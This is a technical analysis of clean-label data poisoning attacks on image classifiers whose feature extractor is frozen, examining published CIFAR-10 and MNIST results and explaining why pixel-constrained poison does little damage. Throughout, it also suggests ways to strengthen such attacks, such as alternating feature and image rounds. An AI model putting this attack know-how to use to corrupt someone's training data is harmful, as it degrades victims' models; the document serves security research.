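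The original TGDA also reduces that work, by training a second network that takes a clean image and its label and outputs a poisoned image. The attacker optimises the weights of this generator instead of thousands of separate images. The attacker first trains the generator to reproduce clean images, so that it tends to produce normal-looking ones. Lu and colleagues (2024) write their equations for the images themselves and say they adapted the earlier code, but don't mention whether they kept the generator.

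### GC on images

GC avoids the inverse Hessian because its bad head stays fixed. Its objective is the same as for poisoned features, except that each feature vector is now $z_j=f(x_j)$ and the attacker can change only the image $x_j$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x_j} = J(x_j)^\top\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_j},$$

where $J(x_j)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the 512 features with respect to the 3,072 pixel values.

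In practice, the attacker uses backpropagation instead of building this matrix. A forward pass through the extractor gives $z_j$, the formula for the linear head gives $\partial\mathcal L/\partial z_j$, and a backward pass gives the gradient with respect to the pixels. Derivatives still pass through the frozen extractor, even though its weights don't update. The clean gradient needs only one pass over the clean data, but every poisoned image has to go through the extractor again after each change. A full run of 2,000 epochs takes 3 million forward and backward passes for 1,500 images, and 100 million for 50,000.

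So far nothing stops the search from turning an image into something that no camera could produce. Lu and colleagues (2024) add two constraints. The first clips poisoned pixels to the range found in clean images. Software usually shifts and rescales pixel values before they enter a network, so in those units the limits are the smallest and largest rescaled values, not 0 and 255. The second constraint is a penalty on the squared distance between the poisoned images $\nu$ and the clean images $\mu'$ from which they started:

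$$\min_{\nu}\;\tfrac12\big\|g(\mu)+\epsilon_d\,g(\nu)\big\|_2^2+\tfrac12\|\mu'-\nu\|_2^2 .$$

The strength of the penalty matters a great deal, but the paper gives results for only one setting. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in one image by 8/255, which Huang and colleagues treat as imperceptible, adds about 1.5 to the penalty. If the penalty is a sum over 1,500 images, the same change to all of them adds about 2,270. For comparison, GC without the penalty stops once its whole objective falls below 1. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they sum or average, or how large the gradient term is at the start, so it is hard to tell how tightly the penalty limits changes to the images. A weaker penalty might have allowed more damage but produced stranger images.

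They also apply both constraints together and report no result for clipping alone, so it is unclear which constraint weakens the attack more.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracy drops, in percentage points, for the same-dataset setting, where the clean head scores 89.71%. GC's target head here comes from a separate GradPC run and scores 53.15%, a drop of 36.56 points.

| Attack on images | 3% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
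|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGDA, no constraints | 4.28 | 5.45 | 13.16 | 19.33 |
| TGDA, with constraints | 2.19 | 2.26 | 6.04 | 11.05 |
| GC, no constraints | 29.54 | 36.06 | 36.56 | 36.56 |
| GC, with constraints | 2.50 | 2.66 | 9.41 | 14.38 |

Without constraints, GC does most of the damage that its target allows. It achieves 81% of the target's drop at a poisoning fraction of 3%, comes within half a point of it at 10%, and matches it exactly at 50% and 100%. Poisoned features already did this much harm at 3%, so optimising pixels instead of features reduces the drop by about 7 points at that fraction, even when the pixels can take any value.

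TGDA is far weaker, and its poor starting signal may be part of the reason. It may also move the classifier mostly in directions that do little harm, as it did in an MNIST experiment with logistic regression that Lu and colleagues (2023) report. With 3% poison, TGDA changed the classifier's parameters by a relative distance of 2.45 but lowered accuracy by only 2.79 points, while GradPC lowered it by 70.87 points with a relative change of 1. GC begins with a head already known to be bad, so it doesn't have to find a harmful direction in small steps.

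The constraints remove nearly all of GC's lead over TGDA. At 3%, GC lowers accuracy by 2.50 points and TGDA lowers it by 2.19, a difference of 31 test images. These results again have no error bars. GC keeps about 8% of its unconstrained effect, while TGDA, whose unconstrained effect is much smaller, keeps about half.

Constrained GC does more damage as the number of poisoned images increases, but the damage grows slowly at first. Raising the poisoning rate from 3% to 10% requires another 3,500 images and increases the accuracy drop by 0.16 points. The drop reaches 9.41 points at 50% and 14.38 points at 100%, where the classifier is still 75.33% accurate.

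The unconstrained images are easy to spot. At a 3% fraction, their magnitude is about 100 times that of clean images, and in the examples Lu and colleagues show, coloured noise completely hides the original frog or truck. At 100%, the magnitude falls to about 5 times that of clean images, because the attacker has 33 times as many images to cancel the same clean gradient and each has to contribute less.

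Lu and colleagues argue that the unconstrained attack is still worth studying because it is not uncommon to train on unsanitised data. This is reasonable if the victim accepts a file of raw numbers, such as a dataset that someone else has preprocessed. It doesn't apply to an attacker who posts pictures on the web, because an ordinary image file can't hold a value 100 times too large, whether or not anybody checks the data. The constrained rows are a better guide to what that attacker could achieve, although they also include the distance penalty, which no file format imposes.

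### Is a frozen extractor harder to poison?

Lu and colleagues (2024) conclude that feasible poison is much harder to construct against a frozen extractor than against a network that the victim trains end to end, with every layer learning from the poisoned data. They base this on how much the constraints weaken the attack. With the frozen extractor and a 3% poisoning fraction, the constraints reduce the accuracy drop caused by GC by 27.04 points, from 29.54 to 2.50. Lu and colleagues put the equivalent reduction in their 2023 work at about 10 points.

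This comparison is weaker than it looks. When Lu and colleagues (2023) ran unconstrained GC against a ResNet-18 trained end to end on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell 13.73 points from 94.95% at a 3% poisoning fraction, so constraints could not have removed 27 points of damage. If they removed 10, 3.73 would remain, compared with 2.50 for the frozen extractor. Most of the difference between 27 and 10 would then come from the strength of the unconstrained attack.

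Without constraints, the frozen extractor is easier to poison. At 3%, GC achieves 81% of its target's damage there, but only 63% in the end-to-end case, where the target head and extractor together would lower accuracy by 21.69 points. One reason, according to the theory in the 2023 paper, is that poison against a whole network has to cancel the gradient for every layer, which means roughly eleven million parameters instead of 5,130. Even perfect cancellation doesn't guarantee success, because the loss of a deep network isn't convex and a victim who starts from random weights may reach different parameters.

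The source of the 10-point figure is also unclear. Lu and colleagues (2023) report no constrained result for CIFAR-10 in the main text or the appendix. They do report clipped attacks on MNIST for the logistic regression discussed earlier, a three-layer fully connected network and a small convolutional network.

| MNIST model | Poisoning fraction | Drop without clipping | Drop with clipping | Share remaining |
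|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3% | 22.79 | 11.28 | 49% |
| Fully connected | 3% | 6.10 | 3.25 | 53% |
| Convolutional | 3% | 9.55 | 5.87 | 61% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 67.01 | 28.99 | 43% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 12.05 | 6.53 | 54% |
| Convolutional | 100% | 23.80 | 13.32 | 56% |

(The first figure for logistic regression appears as 22.97 elsewhere in the same paper, probably because someone swapped two digits.)

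At 3%, the only loss near 10 points is the 11.51 for logistic regression. If that is the source, it is an odd example of end-to-end training, because logistic regression is in effect a linear head without an extractor.

The last column supports the conclusion better than the 27-point comparison does. Clipping leaves between 43% and 61% of the damage on MNIST, whereas the frozen CIFAR-10 extractor leaves 8% at a 3% fraction and 39% at 100%. But the MNIST attacks face no distance penalty, and the datasets and networks also differ. It is also unclear when the clipping happens. Lu and colleagues describe the MNIST version as GC with "clipped output", which suggests that they clipped only after finishing the search. Clipping after every step would help the attacker, because the search could adjust the remaining pixels to make up for what the clipping removed.

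The appearance of the poisoned images also supports the conclusion. Lu and colleagues (2024) point out that when GC attacks end-to-end training, the poisoned CIFAR-10 images still look much like the clean ones, even though nothing in the objective keeps them close. If the pixel values in those images are within the normal range, end-to-end GC does 13.73 points of damage with recognisable pictures, compared with 2.50 points against the frozen extractor. This can't be checked from the printed pictures, which can't display values outside that range, and the 2023 paper doesn't report how large the pixel values are in its CIFAR-10 images.

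TGDA's results can also be compared roughly between end-to-end training and a frozen extractor. Against end-to-end training of a ResNet-18, it lowered accuracy by 5.54 points at 3% and 17.21 at 100%. The unconstrained version did about as well against the frozen extractor, with drops of 4.28 and 19.33, while the constrained version managed 2.19 and 11.05. The constrained results may be the fairer match, because Lu describes the images from the end-to-end attack as visually similar to clean data. On that reading, freezing the extractor cuts TGDA's damage by more than half at 3% and by about a third at 100%.

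A frozen extractor therefore probably makes the attack harder when the images have to look normal, but nobody has measured by how much. This could be measured by running GC against a ResNet-18 trained end to end on CIFAR-10, with the same clipping and penalty, and reporting the accuracy drop. None of the tables listed in Lu's thesis covers that case.

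## Why admissible images rarely produce the features an attack needs

At a poisoning fraction of 3%, GC does nearly all the damage its target head allows when it can set the features freely. When it has to use images that stay close to clean ones, accuracy falls by only 2.50 points. The gap has three possible explanations. It may be that no admissible image has the required features. Such images may exist without gradient descent finding them. Or the search may find images whose features nearly match, but the remaining error may undo the attack when the victim retrains the head.

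An experiment that takes fairly little compute would help to show whether the search is failing or the target features are out of reach. An experimenter could alter some clean images within the permitted limits, record the features of the altered images, and then try to recover those features starting from the originals. The altered images are a known solution, so a failure would be due to the search. If the search succeeds here but still can't match the features from GC, those features are probably out of reach.

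To test how much error the attack tolerates, the experimenter could start with GC's poisoned features and move them gradually towards the features of the finished images, retraining the head at each stage. If most of the damage disappears early in the move, even a near match isn't good enough. If most of it lasts until late, the finished images' features are too far from GC's.

Lu and colleagues (2024) report neither experiment, but they do give the remaining error for one of their methods, which uses a trained decoder to turn features into images. The squared distance between the wanted features and the features of the resulting images was about 150. If that figure is for one image, each of the 512 features is typically off by about 0.54, but if it is the total for 1,500 images, the error is much smaller. They don't say which it is, or how large ordinary features are, so we can't tell from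 this figure whether the match is close.

### Features that no image has

*Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (2023) explains that an attacker who has computed a feature vector can't always find an object with those features. Researchers who study attacks on malware detectors call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. For software, the mapping to features is neither invertible nor differentiable, so the attacker has to approximate.

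*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describes this problem in terms of side-effect features. Suppose the attacker wants to change an object's features from $x$ to $x+\delta^*$. A real change to the object, such as inserting working code into a program, tends to alter other features too, so the result is $x+\delta^*+\eta$, where $\eta$ is the side effect. The paper also shows that an attack with real objects can succeed only if an attack on features can. GC's strong results in feature space therefore leave an attack with images possible but don't guarantee one.

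In preliminary experiments on Android malware, *PAD* (2023) found that side effects did not noticeably weaken attacks in one widely used feature set. But malware only has to cross a detector's decision boundary, and many different feature vectors do that.

Images are easier to work with than software in one way, because the extractor is differentiable and the attacker can correct for side effects at every step. Some feature vectors are still impossible to produce. A standard ResNet-18 computes each of its 512 features by averaging the outputs of rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero, so no image can produce a negative feature. GC in feature space doesn't enforce this limit. If a poisoned vector has negative entries, its distance from the features of any image is at least the length of its negative part. Lu and colleagues don't report how many of their vectors have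 negative entries, though anyone with the vectors could count them. An attacker could avoid the problem by setting negative values to zero after each step.

Even if no admissible images can produce GC's particular features, another set of poisoned images might work. Matching GC's 1,500 feature vectors means matching 768,000 numbers, but the attack only has to cancel the clean gradient for the head. That gradient has 5,130 entries, of which 4,617 are independent because the errors for the ten classes add up to zero. Many different sets of features therefore produce the same total gradient.

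Without limits on the pixels, GC on images matched its target's damage at the larger budgets, so gradient descent through the extractor can produce useful poison. It may have done so mainly by making the pixel values enormous. Far outside the normal pixel range, a frozen ResNet is nearly linear in the scale of its input, so an image with pixel values 100 times too large has features that are very roughly 100 times too large, and large features contribute large gradients. Clipping the pixels prevents this, so the search has to find images whose features point in the right direction. GC could set that direction directly when it optimised the features themselves.

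### Strong and weak directions

Basic calculus shows why some feature changes are much harder to produce than others. Near a clean image $b$, the extractor is approximately linear, so changing the image by a small amount $d$ changes its features by about $Jd$, where $J$ is the extractor's Jacobian at $b$. Let $v$ be the feature change the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a close match and a small image change can minimise

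$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|Jd-v\|_2^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|d\|_2^2 .$$

The match weight $\gamma$ sets the penalty for errors in the features, and the closeness weight $\beta$ sets the penalty for changes to the image. Lu and colleagues use the same objective in their feature-matching attack, but with the extractor's actual output instead of the linear approximation.

The singular value decomposition of $J$ splits this into separate one-dimensional problems. It pairs perpendicular directions in image space with perpendicular directions in feature space, and gives each pair a number $s$, its singular value. Moving the image by one unit along one of these directions moves the features by $s$ units along its partner and not at all along the others. If the attacker wants a feature change of $v_s$ along one direction and moves the image by $a$, the objective for that direction is

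$$\frac{\gamma}{2}(sa-v_s)^2+\frac{\beta}{2}a^2, \qquad\text{with its minimum at}\qquad a=\frac{\gamma s}{\gamma s^2+\beta}\,v_s .$$

The features then move by $sa$, so the share of the wanted change that the attacker achieves is

$$\frac{\gamma s^2}{\gamma s^2+\beta}.$$

Suppose $\gamma=1$ and the extractor has a strong direction with singular value $s=10$ and a weak one with $s=0.1$. These values are made up because Lu and colleagues report no singular values for their extractors.

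| Singular value $s$ | Closeness weight $\beta$ | Share of wanted change achieved | Image change per unit of wanted feature change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 99.8% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 3.8% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 99.95% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 16.7% | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 10 |

With $\beta=0.25$, the attacker achieves almost all of the wanted feature change in the strong direction and almost none in the weak one. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.05 raises the share achieved in the weak direction to about 17%, but the image then changes more than four times as much. Matching the wanted features exactly in the weak direction requires an image change 100 times as large as in the strong direction. The attacker achieves half of the wanted change in a direction where $s=\sqrt{\beta/\gamma}$, which is 0.5 for the larger $\beta$ and about 0.22 for the smaller.

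A hard limit on pixel changes has a similar effect. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and none may change by more than 8/255, a CIFAR-10 image can move a distance of at most 1.74. A move of that size could shift the features by up to about 17 in the strong direction, but by no more than 0.17 in the weak one.

In this example, all three explanations can look the same from the result alone. With $\beta=0.25$, gradient descent finds the optimum but still misses 96% of the wanted change in the weak direction. An image that matches exactly exists, but it is so far from $b$ that the penalty outweighs the better match. A better search algorithm therefore wouldn't fix the failure.

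### Adversarial examples and the open puzzle

Lu and colleagues (2024) report that constrained images can't easily produce the feature change needed to attack a frozen extractor, even though that change is relatively small. They call this possibly counterintuitive, because adversarial examples, which are images with a small and often invisible change that makes a network misclassify them, can have features far from those of the original images. They leave the question for future work.

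The difference between strong and weak directions explains much of the puzzle. An adversarial example usually only has to move the features across a decision boundary, so an attacker can choose whichever direction needs the smallest image change. The largest singular values determine how far a small image change can move the features. A prescribed feature change can include weak directions, where the size of the image change needed depends on the smallest singular values. In the illustration, an image change of length 0.1 moves the features by 1 in the strong direction, but moving them by only 0.1 in the weak direction takes an image change of length 1.

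GC makes this worse because it chooses its features without using $J$, so its objective does not favour feature changes that small pixel changes can produce.

An attack can move an image's features far from their original values without moving them in a useful direction, as *Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper tests attacks on detectors of AI-generated images that consist of a frozen network and a small trained head. The attacker knows the frozen network but not the head, and alters the image at test time. Against a detector built on CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, a simple attack that pushes the network's output features away from their original values succeeded on 50% of the images the detector had classified correctly. Adding a linear layer trained on real and fake images, and pushing the features in that layer's output space,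 raised the success rate to 83%. The full method, which also uses text descriptions of the two classes, succeeded every time. Against a detector built on DINOv2, an earlier version of DINOv3, the three success rates were 28%, 49% and 56%.

The added layer helps the attacker find the feature changes that matter for telling real images from fake ones. The attacker still has to cross only one boundary, so even the perfect result with CLIP is little evidence of how well images could match a complete feature vector.

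The singular values describe only the effect of small changes. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) tested how much this matters by searching for a feature match using a linear approximation of the network around the starting image. The resulting images stayed at least 80% as far from the target features as the starting image was. Searching with the real network got much closer. In the fifth convolutional layer, the starting image and the matched image shared only about a third of their active units. A search that keeps recalculating $J$ can therefore reach features that the linear approximation would rule out, and a direction that is weak at $b$ may become stronger along the way.

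### What feature inversion shows about the search

In separate work, researchers recover images from their features, mostly to find out what information a network keeps. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, look for an image $x$ that minimises the distance between its features and those of a real image, plus a penalty on unnatural images. One version of the penalty discourages extreme pixel values, and another discourages sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. They solve this non-convex problem by gradient descent with momentum, starting from random noise.

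These tests come close to the first experiment suggested above, because the original image is always an exact match. The search still doesn't find an exact match. On HOG features, a hand-designed description of the directions of edges in an image, the average error was 28.1% after normalisation. Replacing HOG's abrupt sorting of edges into bins with a smoother version reduced the error to 10.7%. The penalty on unnatural images accounts for an unknown part of both errors, and HOG isn't a trained network. But the difference suggests that the smoothness of the extractor affects how well gradient descent can match its features.

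Mahendran and Vedaldi also show that many images can have nearly the same features, which helps an attacker, who needs only one of them. From the same 1,000 numbers near the end of a convolutional network, they reconstructed five different images that are practically equivalent to the network. Their penalty also allows a wider range of images than Lu and colleagues' does, because it favours natural-looking images in general rather than images close to one particular photograph. An attacker could use it instead of the closeness penalty, although the image would still have to look like its label.

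In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) train a second network to turn features back into images, which avoids a separate search for each image. It recovered colours and rough contours from the higher layers of a network trained on ImageNet. A network like this always outputs an image, even if no image has the features it was given, so the attacker has to run the output through the extractor to check that its features match the target.

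Sabour and colleagues study the case closest to the attacker's, because their images have to stay near a given starting image. They alter a source image so that its features resemble those of an unrelated guide image, without changing any pixel value by more than a fixed amount. The table gives the distance that remains between the features of the altered image and those of the guide, as a share of the original distance, for a layer of 4,096 features in the network Caffenet.

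| Largest pixel change (out of 255) | Remaining distance, trained network | Remaining distance, random orthonormal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 34% |
| 10 | 12% | 12% |
| 25 | 5% | 5% |

With a limit of 10, a change that people hardly notice closed 88% of the gap. Results were nearly identical with random weights, which suggests that the network's structure makes this possible more than its training does. In a test on 100 pairs, the network assigned 95 of the altered images to the guide's class and none to the source's.

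This evidence that gradient descent can match features with normal-looking images may not carry over to GC on CIFAR-10. The guide is a real image, so the extractor can produce its features, and Sabour and colleagues found that the altered images' features also looked typical of natural images. Neither is guaranteed for GC's features. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a similar search whose target can be any vector, not only a real image's features. However, there may be no image that matches a given vector.

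The other reason is that the images are small. Sabour and colleagues report that their method worked on some low-resolution images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but for others they had to relax the limit until traces of the guide became visible. A CIFAR-10 image has 6 pixel values for each of the ResNet-18's 512 features, compared with about 38 for each of the 4,096 features in the Caffenet layer. Having fewer pixel values per feature may make matching harder, although Sabour and colleagues found no simple relation between a layer's number of features and how closely they could match it.

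How an extractor was trained also matters. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary ResNet-50 networks with robust ones, trained to classify images correctly even after the worst small change to the pixels. They could consistently get close to another image's features in the ordinary networks without moving far from the starting image, but in the robust networks they couldn't get close until the permitted change was much larger than the changes used in training. The images that did match looked like the target, so an attacker who needed a frog with the features of a truck would probably end up with a picture of a truck. A robust extractor might therefore protect a linear head against clean-label poison, but Engstrom and colleagues did not test poisoning.

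For the CIFAR-10 attack itself, the only direct sign of a problem with the search comes from changing the starting image. Lu and colleagues (2024) found that feature matching reached a lower final value when each search started from the clean image with the nearest features. The search may have been getting stuck before, or the original starting image may have had no good match nearby. The result doesn't separate these explanations, because the penalty measures distance from the starting image, so a new start also changes which images have a low penalty.

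Gradient descent can also fail to find a suitable image when one exists. If one of the ResNet's features is zero because all the units that feed into it are switched off, its gradient is also zero, and small pixel changes usually leave it at zero. The search then has no direct signal for raising that feature, though changes made for other reasons may switch it on.

### What a leftover gradient does

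Suppose the search ends with features that nearly match, leaving a residual $r$ in the total gradient at the target head $\hat\omega$. Retraining then moves the head until the total gradient is zero. By the same first-order reasoning as in TGDA, with $H$ the Hessian of the pooled loss at $\hat\omega$, the retrained head is

$$\omega_*\approx\hat\omega-H^{-1}r .$$

Lu and colleagues (2023) use the length of the leftover gradient as a rough measure of how closely retraining will approach the target. The measure is rough because two leftover gradients of the same length can move the head by very different amounts, depending on their directions. The effect on accuracy also depends on whether the move changes which class scores highest.

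The earlier one-dimensional example shows how much error an attack can have and still succeed. With the target $w=-0.1$, a poisoning fraction of 0.189 is just enough if the poison is at −12.8. Suppose the attacker can't get the poison that far out.

| Position of the poison | Residual at the target | $w$ predicted by the formula | $w$ after retraining | Clean points misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
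| −12.8 | 0.00 | −0.100 | −0.100 | All |
| −6.4 | −0.11 | −0.046 | −0.048 | All |
| −4 | −0.22 | 0.127 | 0.123 | None |

With the poison at −6.4, half as far out as it should be, the retrained head ends up about halfway between the target and zero. It still gets every clean point wrong, and this changes only when $w$ crosses zero, with the poison at about −5.3. By −4, the head gets every point right. On real data the attack would weaken more gradually, because different test images change class at different points.

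The published results also suggest that attacks can work even when some gradient remains. On MNIST, GC did most of the damage its target would do, with a budget well below the threshold. On CIFAR-10, the stopping rule that Lu and colleagues (2024) use allows a residual of length up to 1.41, and the poisoned features were still almost as harmful as the target head. They don't report the final residual for each run.

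Errors from image matching may be more harmful than these results suggest, because they don't average out. If an image's features are off by a small vector $e$, its gradient for class $k$ changes by about

$$(p_k-y_k)\,e+p_k\Big(\hat w_k\cdot e-\sum_m p_m\,\hat w_m\cdot e\Big)z ,$$

and the residual adds up such changes over all the poisoned images. Random errors would partly cancel in this sum. But the closeness penalty makes every image fall short in its weak directions. If many images share the same weak directions and need similar changes along them, their errors point the same way and add up. The experiment that moves the features gradually from GC's vectors to those of the finished images would include this effect, while adding random noise to the vectors would miss it.

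### Fewer gradients to cancel

When the extractor is frozen, the poison has to cancel only the head's gradient. Lu and colleagues (2023) prove that, for any choice of head and extractor weights, poison that cancels the gradient of the whole network also cancels the gradient of the head. Freezing the extractor therefore can't make exact cancellation harder, as long as the extractor's weights and the target head are the same with and without freezing.

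Comparing the number of adjustable pixel values with the number of conditions suggests the same thing. At a 3% poisoning fraction, the attacker can adjust about 4.6 million pixel values, far more than the 4,617 independent conditions for the head but fewer than the conditions for a whole ResNet-18. But this comparison doesn't measure how far an admissible image change can move the quantity in each condition. As with the weak directions, an equation can have many solutions that are all too far from a clean image to be admissible.

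The two attacks also have different targets. When the victim trains the network end to end, the attacker can choose target parameters that change every layer slightly. With a frozen extractor, the attacker can only damage the head, and the clean images keep their good features. The poison has to keep the head inaccurate even though the head also trains on clean data that a linear layer can classify with almost 90% accuracy.

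An image also has more ways to influence training when every layer is learning. The gradient for the first layer depends directly on the pixel values, and the gradients for later layers depend on the outputs of the layers before them. With a frozen extractor, an image can influence training only through its 512 features and its label.

End-to-end training can change which directions are strong. If a faint pattern helps predict the labels of the poisoned images, the network can learn to respond to it more strongly, which increases the poison's influence as training continues. The attack may then do damage without reaching its target parameters. A frozen extractor responds to the pattern in the same way throughout training, so the attacker is limited to the directions that were already strong after pre-training.

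## Splitting the attack into three stages

GC on images has to cancel the clean gradient and keep the images normal at the same time, and it lowered accuracy by only 2.50 points at a 3% poisoning fraction. Lu and colleagues (2024) instead meet these requirements one at a time, in what they call a feature-targeted attack. The attacker first picks a bad head, then computes poisoned features that would hold training at that head, and finally searches for images that produce those features.

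The approach depends on a frozen extractor. *SaTML Rebuttal*, the replies to the paper's reviewers, points out that end-to-end training gives the attacker no fixed features to target, because the features an image produces change as the network learns.

### A separate variable for the features

Let $\zeta$ be a set of poisoned feature vectors, one for each poisoned image, and let $g(\zeta)$ be their average gradient at the target head. The constrained problem from GC on images then becomes

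$$\min_{\nu\in\Gamma,\;\zeta=f(\nu)}\;\tfrac12\big\|g(\mu)+\epsilon_d\,g(\zeta)\big\|_2^2 .$$

So far this is the same problem, since $\zeta$ is only a new name for $f(\nu)$. The change comes when Lu and colleagues replace both constraints with penalties:

$$\min_{\nu,\,\zeta}\;\tfrac12\big\|g(\mu)+\epsilon_d\,g(\zeta)\big\|_2^2+\frac{\gamma}{2}\|f(\nu)-\zeta\|_2^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\|\mu'-\nu\|_2^2 .$$

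The wanted features $\zeta$ can now differ from the features of the images, with a penalty set by the match weight $\gamma$, and the images can move away from the clean images $\mu'$, with a penalty set by the closeness weight $\beta$. Only the images reach the victim, so a small first term helps the attacker little unless the second term is small too.

Lu and colleagues split the attack into three stages, although an attacker could minimise all three terms together. They first take the target head from GradPC, then run GC on the features using only the first term, and finally hold $\zeta$ fixed while they search for images using the other two terms.

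This makes the image search much simpler. When GC works on pixels, the gradient for each image depends on the residual left by all the others, so the attacker has to optimise 1,500 images jointly towards a target that changes at every step. Once $\zeta$ is fixed, the remaining terms are sums over separate images, so the attacker can solve 1,500 small problems separately, each with a fixed target.

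But the images can no longer make up for one another's errors. If one image falls short, direct GC can adjust the others to compensate, whereas the staged search keeps steering each image towards its original target. The GC step on features can also produce target features that no admissible image has.

The size of the poisoned features suggests that this may be a real problem at small budgets. In the IEEE version of the paper, Lu and colleagues write that the poisoned features at a 3% fraction are "4×" larger than normal ones, so the preprint's unclear figure of $4\times10^{-2}$ was probably a misprint. Features four times the normal size would be hard to get from an image with ordinary pixel values. At fractions of 20% and above, the poisoned features lie within the normal range, so size alone can't explain a poor match there.

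### What another round could correct

The published algorithm has an optional step that could help with unreachable features. After each gradient step on $\zeta$, with step size $\eta$, it sets

$$\zeta\leftarrow\frac{\zeta+\eta\gamma f(\nu)}{1+\eta\gamma},$$

which moves the wanted features slightly towards the features that the current images have. An outer loop can then alternate between updating the features and updating the images.

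Lu and colleagues ran the outer loop only once, with 2,000 steps for the images. In a single round, the algorithm finishes computing $\zeta$ before any image has changed, so the optional step can only pull the wanted features towards those of the starting images. It can't correct for features that the image search later fails to produce. A second round without the optional step wouldn't correct for them either, because the plain GC step on features doesn't use the images.

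A small example shows how much additional rounds might help. Take the strong and weak directions from earlier, with singular values of 10 and 0.1, and set $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0.25$. Suppose the gradient cancels whenever the changes in the features along the two directions add up to 1. Starting from the clean features, gradient descent goes to the nearest solution, which is a change of 0.5 in each direction. The image search then achieves nearly all of the change in the strong direction and about 4% of the change in the weak one.

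Now let the attacker return to the features, pick the solution nearest to what the image has actually achieved, and search again. (This is a stricter version of the optional step, which only pulls $\zeta$ part of the way.)

| Round | Wanted change in strong direction | Wanted change in weak direction | Total change achieved | Length of image change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
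| 2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| After many rounds | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

The total nearly doubles, and the image ends up closer to the original than after the first round. The first round used most of its image change on a direction that hardly responds, and the later rounds shift the requested change to the direction that does. A real extractor isn't linear and a real attack must meet thousands of conditions, so the gain could be much smaller. Still, the reported results all come from the equivalent of the first row.

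### Decoder inversion

One way to turn features into images is to train a decoder to reverse the extractor, as Dosovitskiy and Brox did. Lu and colleagues keep the extractor frozen and train the decoder to rebuild clean CIFAR-10 images from their features. The training loss combines the average absolute pixel error with a measure of structural similarity at several scales.

The plain version reconstructs images badly. Lu and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo, the contrastive method also used for the transfer setting's extractor, and found that the decoder missed the images' detailed structure. Training the extractor and decoder together recovered more detail, but the reconstructions were still not good. They suggest that extractors trained by contrastive learning may not suit image reconstruction. This makes sense, because SimCLR, for example, trains the network to give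 the same output whatever the crop or colour distortion, and the decoder needs the crop and colour information.

They solve this with a U-Net, whose skip connections pass the outputs of the extractor's intermediate layers straight to the decoder. The reconstructions are then excellent, even though the extractor stays frozen.

But the skip connections create a problem for poisoning, because the decoder now needs intermediate outputs as well as a final feature vector. A poisoned feature vector has no intermediate outputs, since it never came from an image. Lu and colleagues instead supply those of the clean image that GC started from. The decoder then receives the poison through one input and a nearly complete description of a clean photograph through the others. The first layer of a ResNet-18, before any downsampling, produces 64 channels, or 65,536 numbers for a 32 by 32 image, compared with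 512 in the final features.

Training does not push the decoder to favour the 512 final features over the skip connections. During training, both inputs come from the same clean image, so the decoder can score very well by copying the picture from the skip connections and ignoring the final features. The two inputs conflict only during the attack. Lu and colleagues found that the skip connections largely dominated the poisoned images, which look harmless and stay in the normal pixel range but carry little of the poison. This helps explain why the squared feature error stayed near 150.

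The attacker can't easily adjust this balance, because decoder inversion has no equivalent of $\beta$. During training, the attacker could run the decoder's output back through the extractor and penalise any mismatch with the features the decoder was given. This would at least make the output depend on those features. Lu and colleagues don't report trying it.

### Feature matching

The alternative is to search for each image directly, adapting the method that Shafahi and colleagues used to match the features of one real photograph. For a wanted feature vector $z$ and a clean starting image $b$, feature matching minimises

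$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\|f(x)-z\|_2^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\|x-b\|_2^2 .$$

Each step has two parts. A gradient step first changes the pixels to bring the image's features closer to $z$, giving an intermediate image $\hat x$. A proximal step then moves the result back towards the clean image:

$$x\leftarrow\frac{\hat x+\eta\beta\, b}{1+\eta\beta}.$$

This is a weighted average of the two images. With the starting step size of 0.1, it removes about 2.4% of the difference from the clean image at $\beta=0.25$ and about 0.5% at $\beta=0.05$. The step size falls gradually over the run.

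The search comes to rest when the two parts balance, which happens when

$$\beta\,(x-b)=\gamma\,J(x)^\top\big(z-f(x)\big).$$

If the features matched exactly, the right-hand side would be zero and $x$ would have to equal $b$. So a search that has converged always leaves some error in the features, unless the clean image already has the wanted ones.

### Choosing the starting images

GC can move a feature vector far from the clean image it came from, so that image may be a poor starting point for the search. Lu and colleagues instead compare each poisoned vector with the features of every clean training image and start from the nearest. At a 3% fraction this takes 75 million comparisons of 512-number vectors, but the attacker runs the clean images through the extractor only once. The change lowered the final value of the objective and made the search much faster. The procedure allows several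 poisoned vectors to start from the same image.

To keep the poison clean-label, Lu and colleagues replace the label that the vector had during GC with the label of the photograph used as the new starting image. This can undo the optimisation done in GC, because a sample's gradient depends on both its label and its features.

Suppose GC has moved a vector labelled "frog" to a point where the target head assigns a probability of 0.78 to frog and 0.22 to truck. With two classes, this is about the confidence at which a poisoned point does most to offset the clean gradient. The head's errors are −0.22 for frog and +0.22 for truck. If the nearest photograph is a truck and the point takes its label, the errors become +0.78 and −0.78. Even if the image matches the features perfectly, its gradient then points in the opposite direction and is more than three times as large, so it pulls training away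 from the target head.

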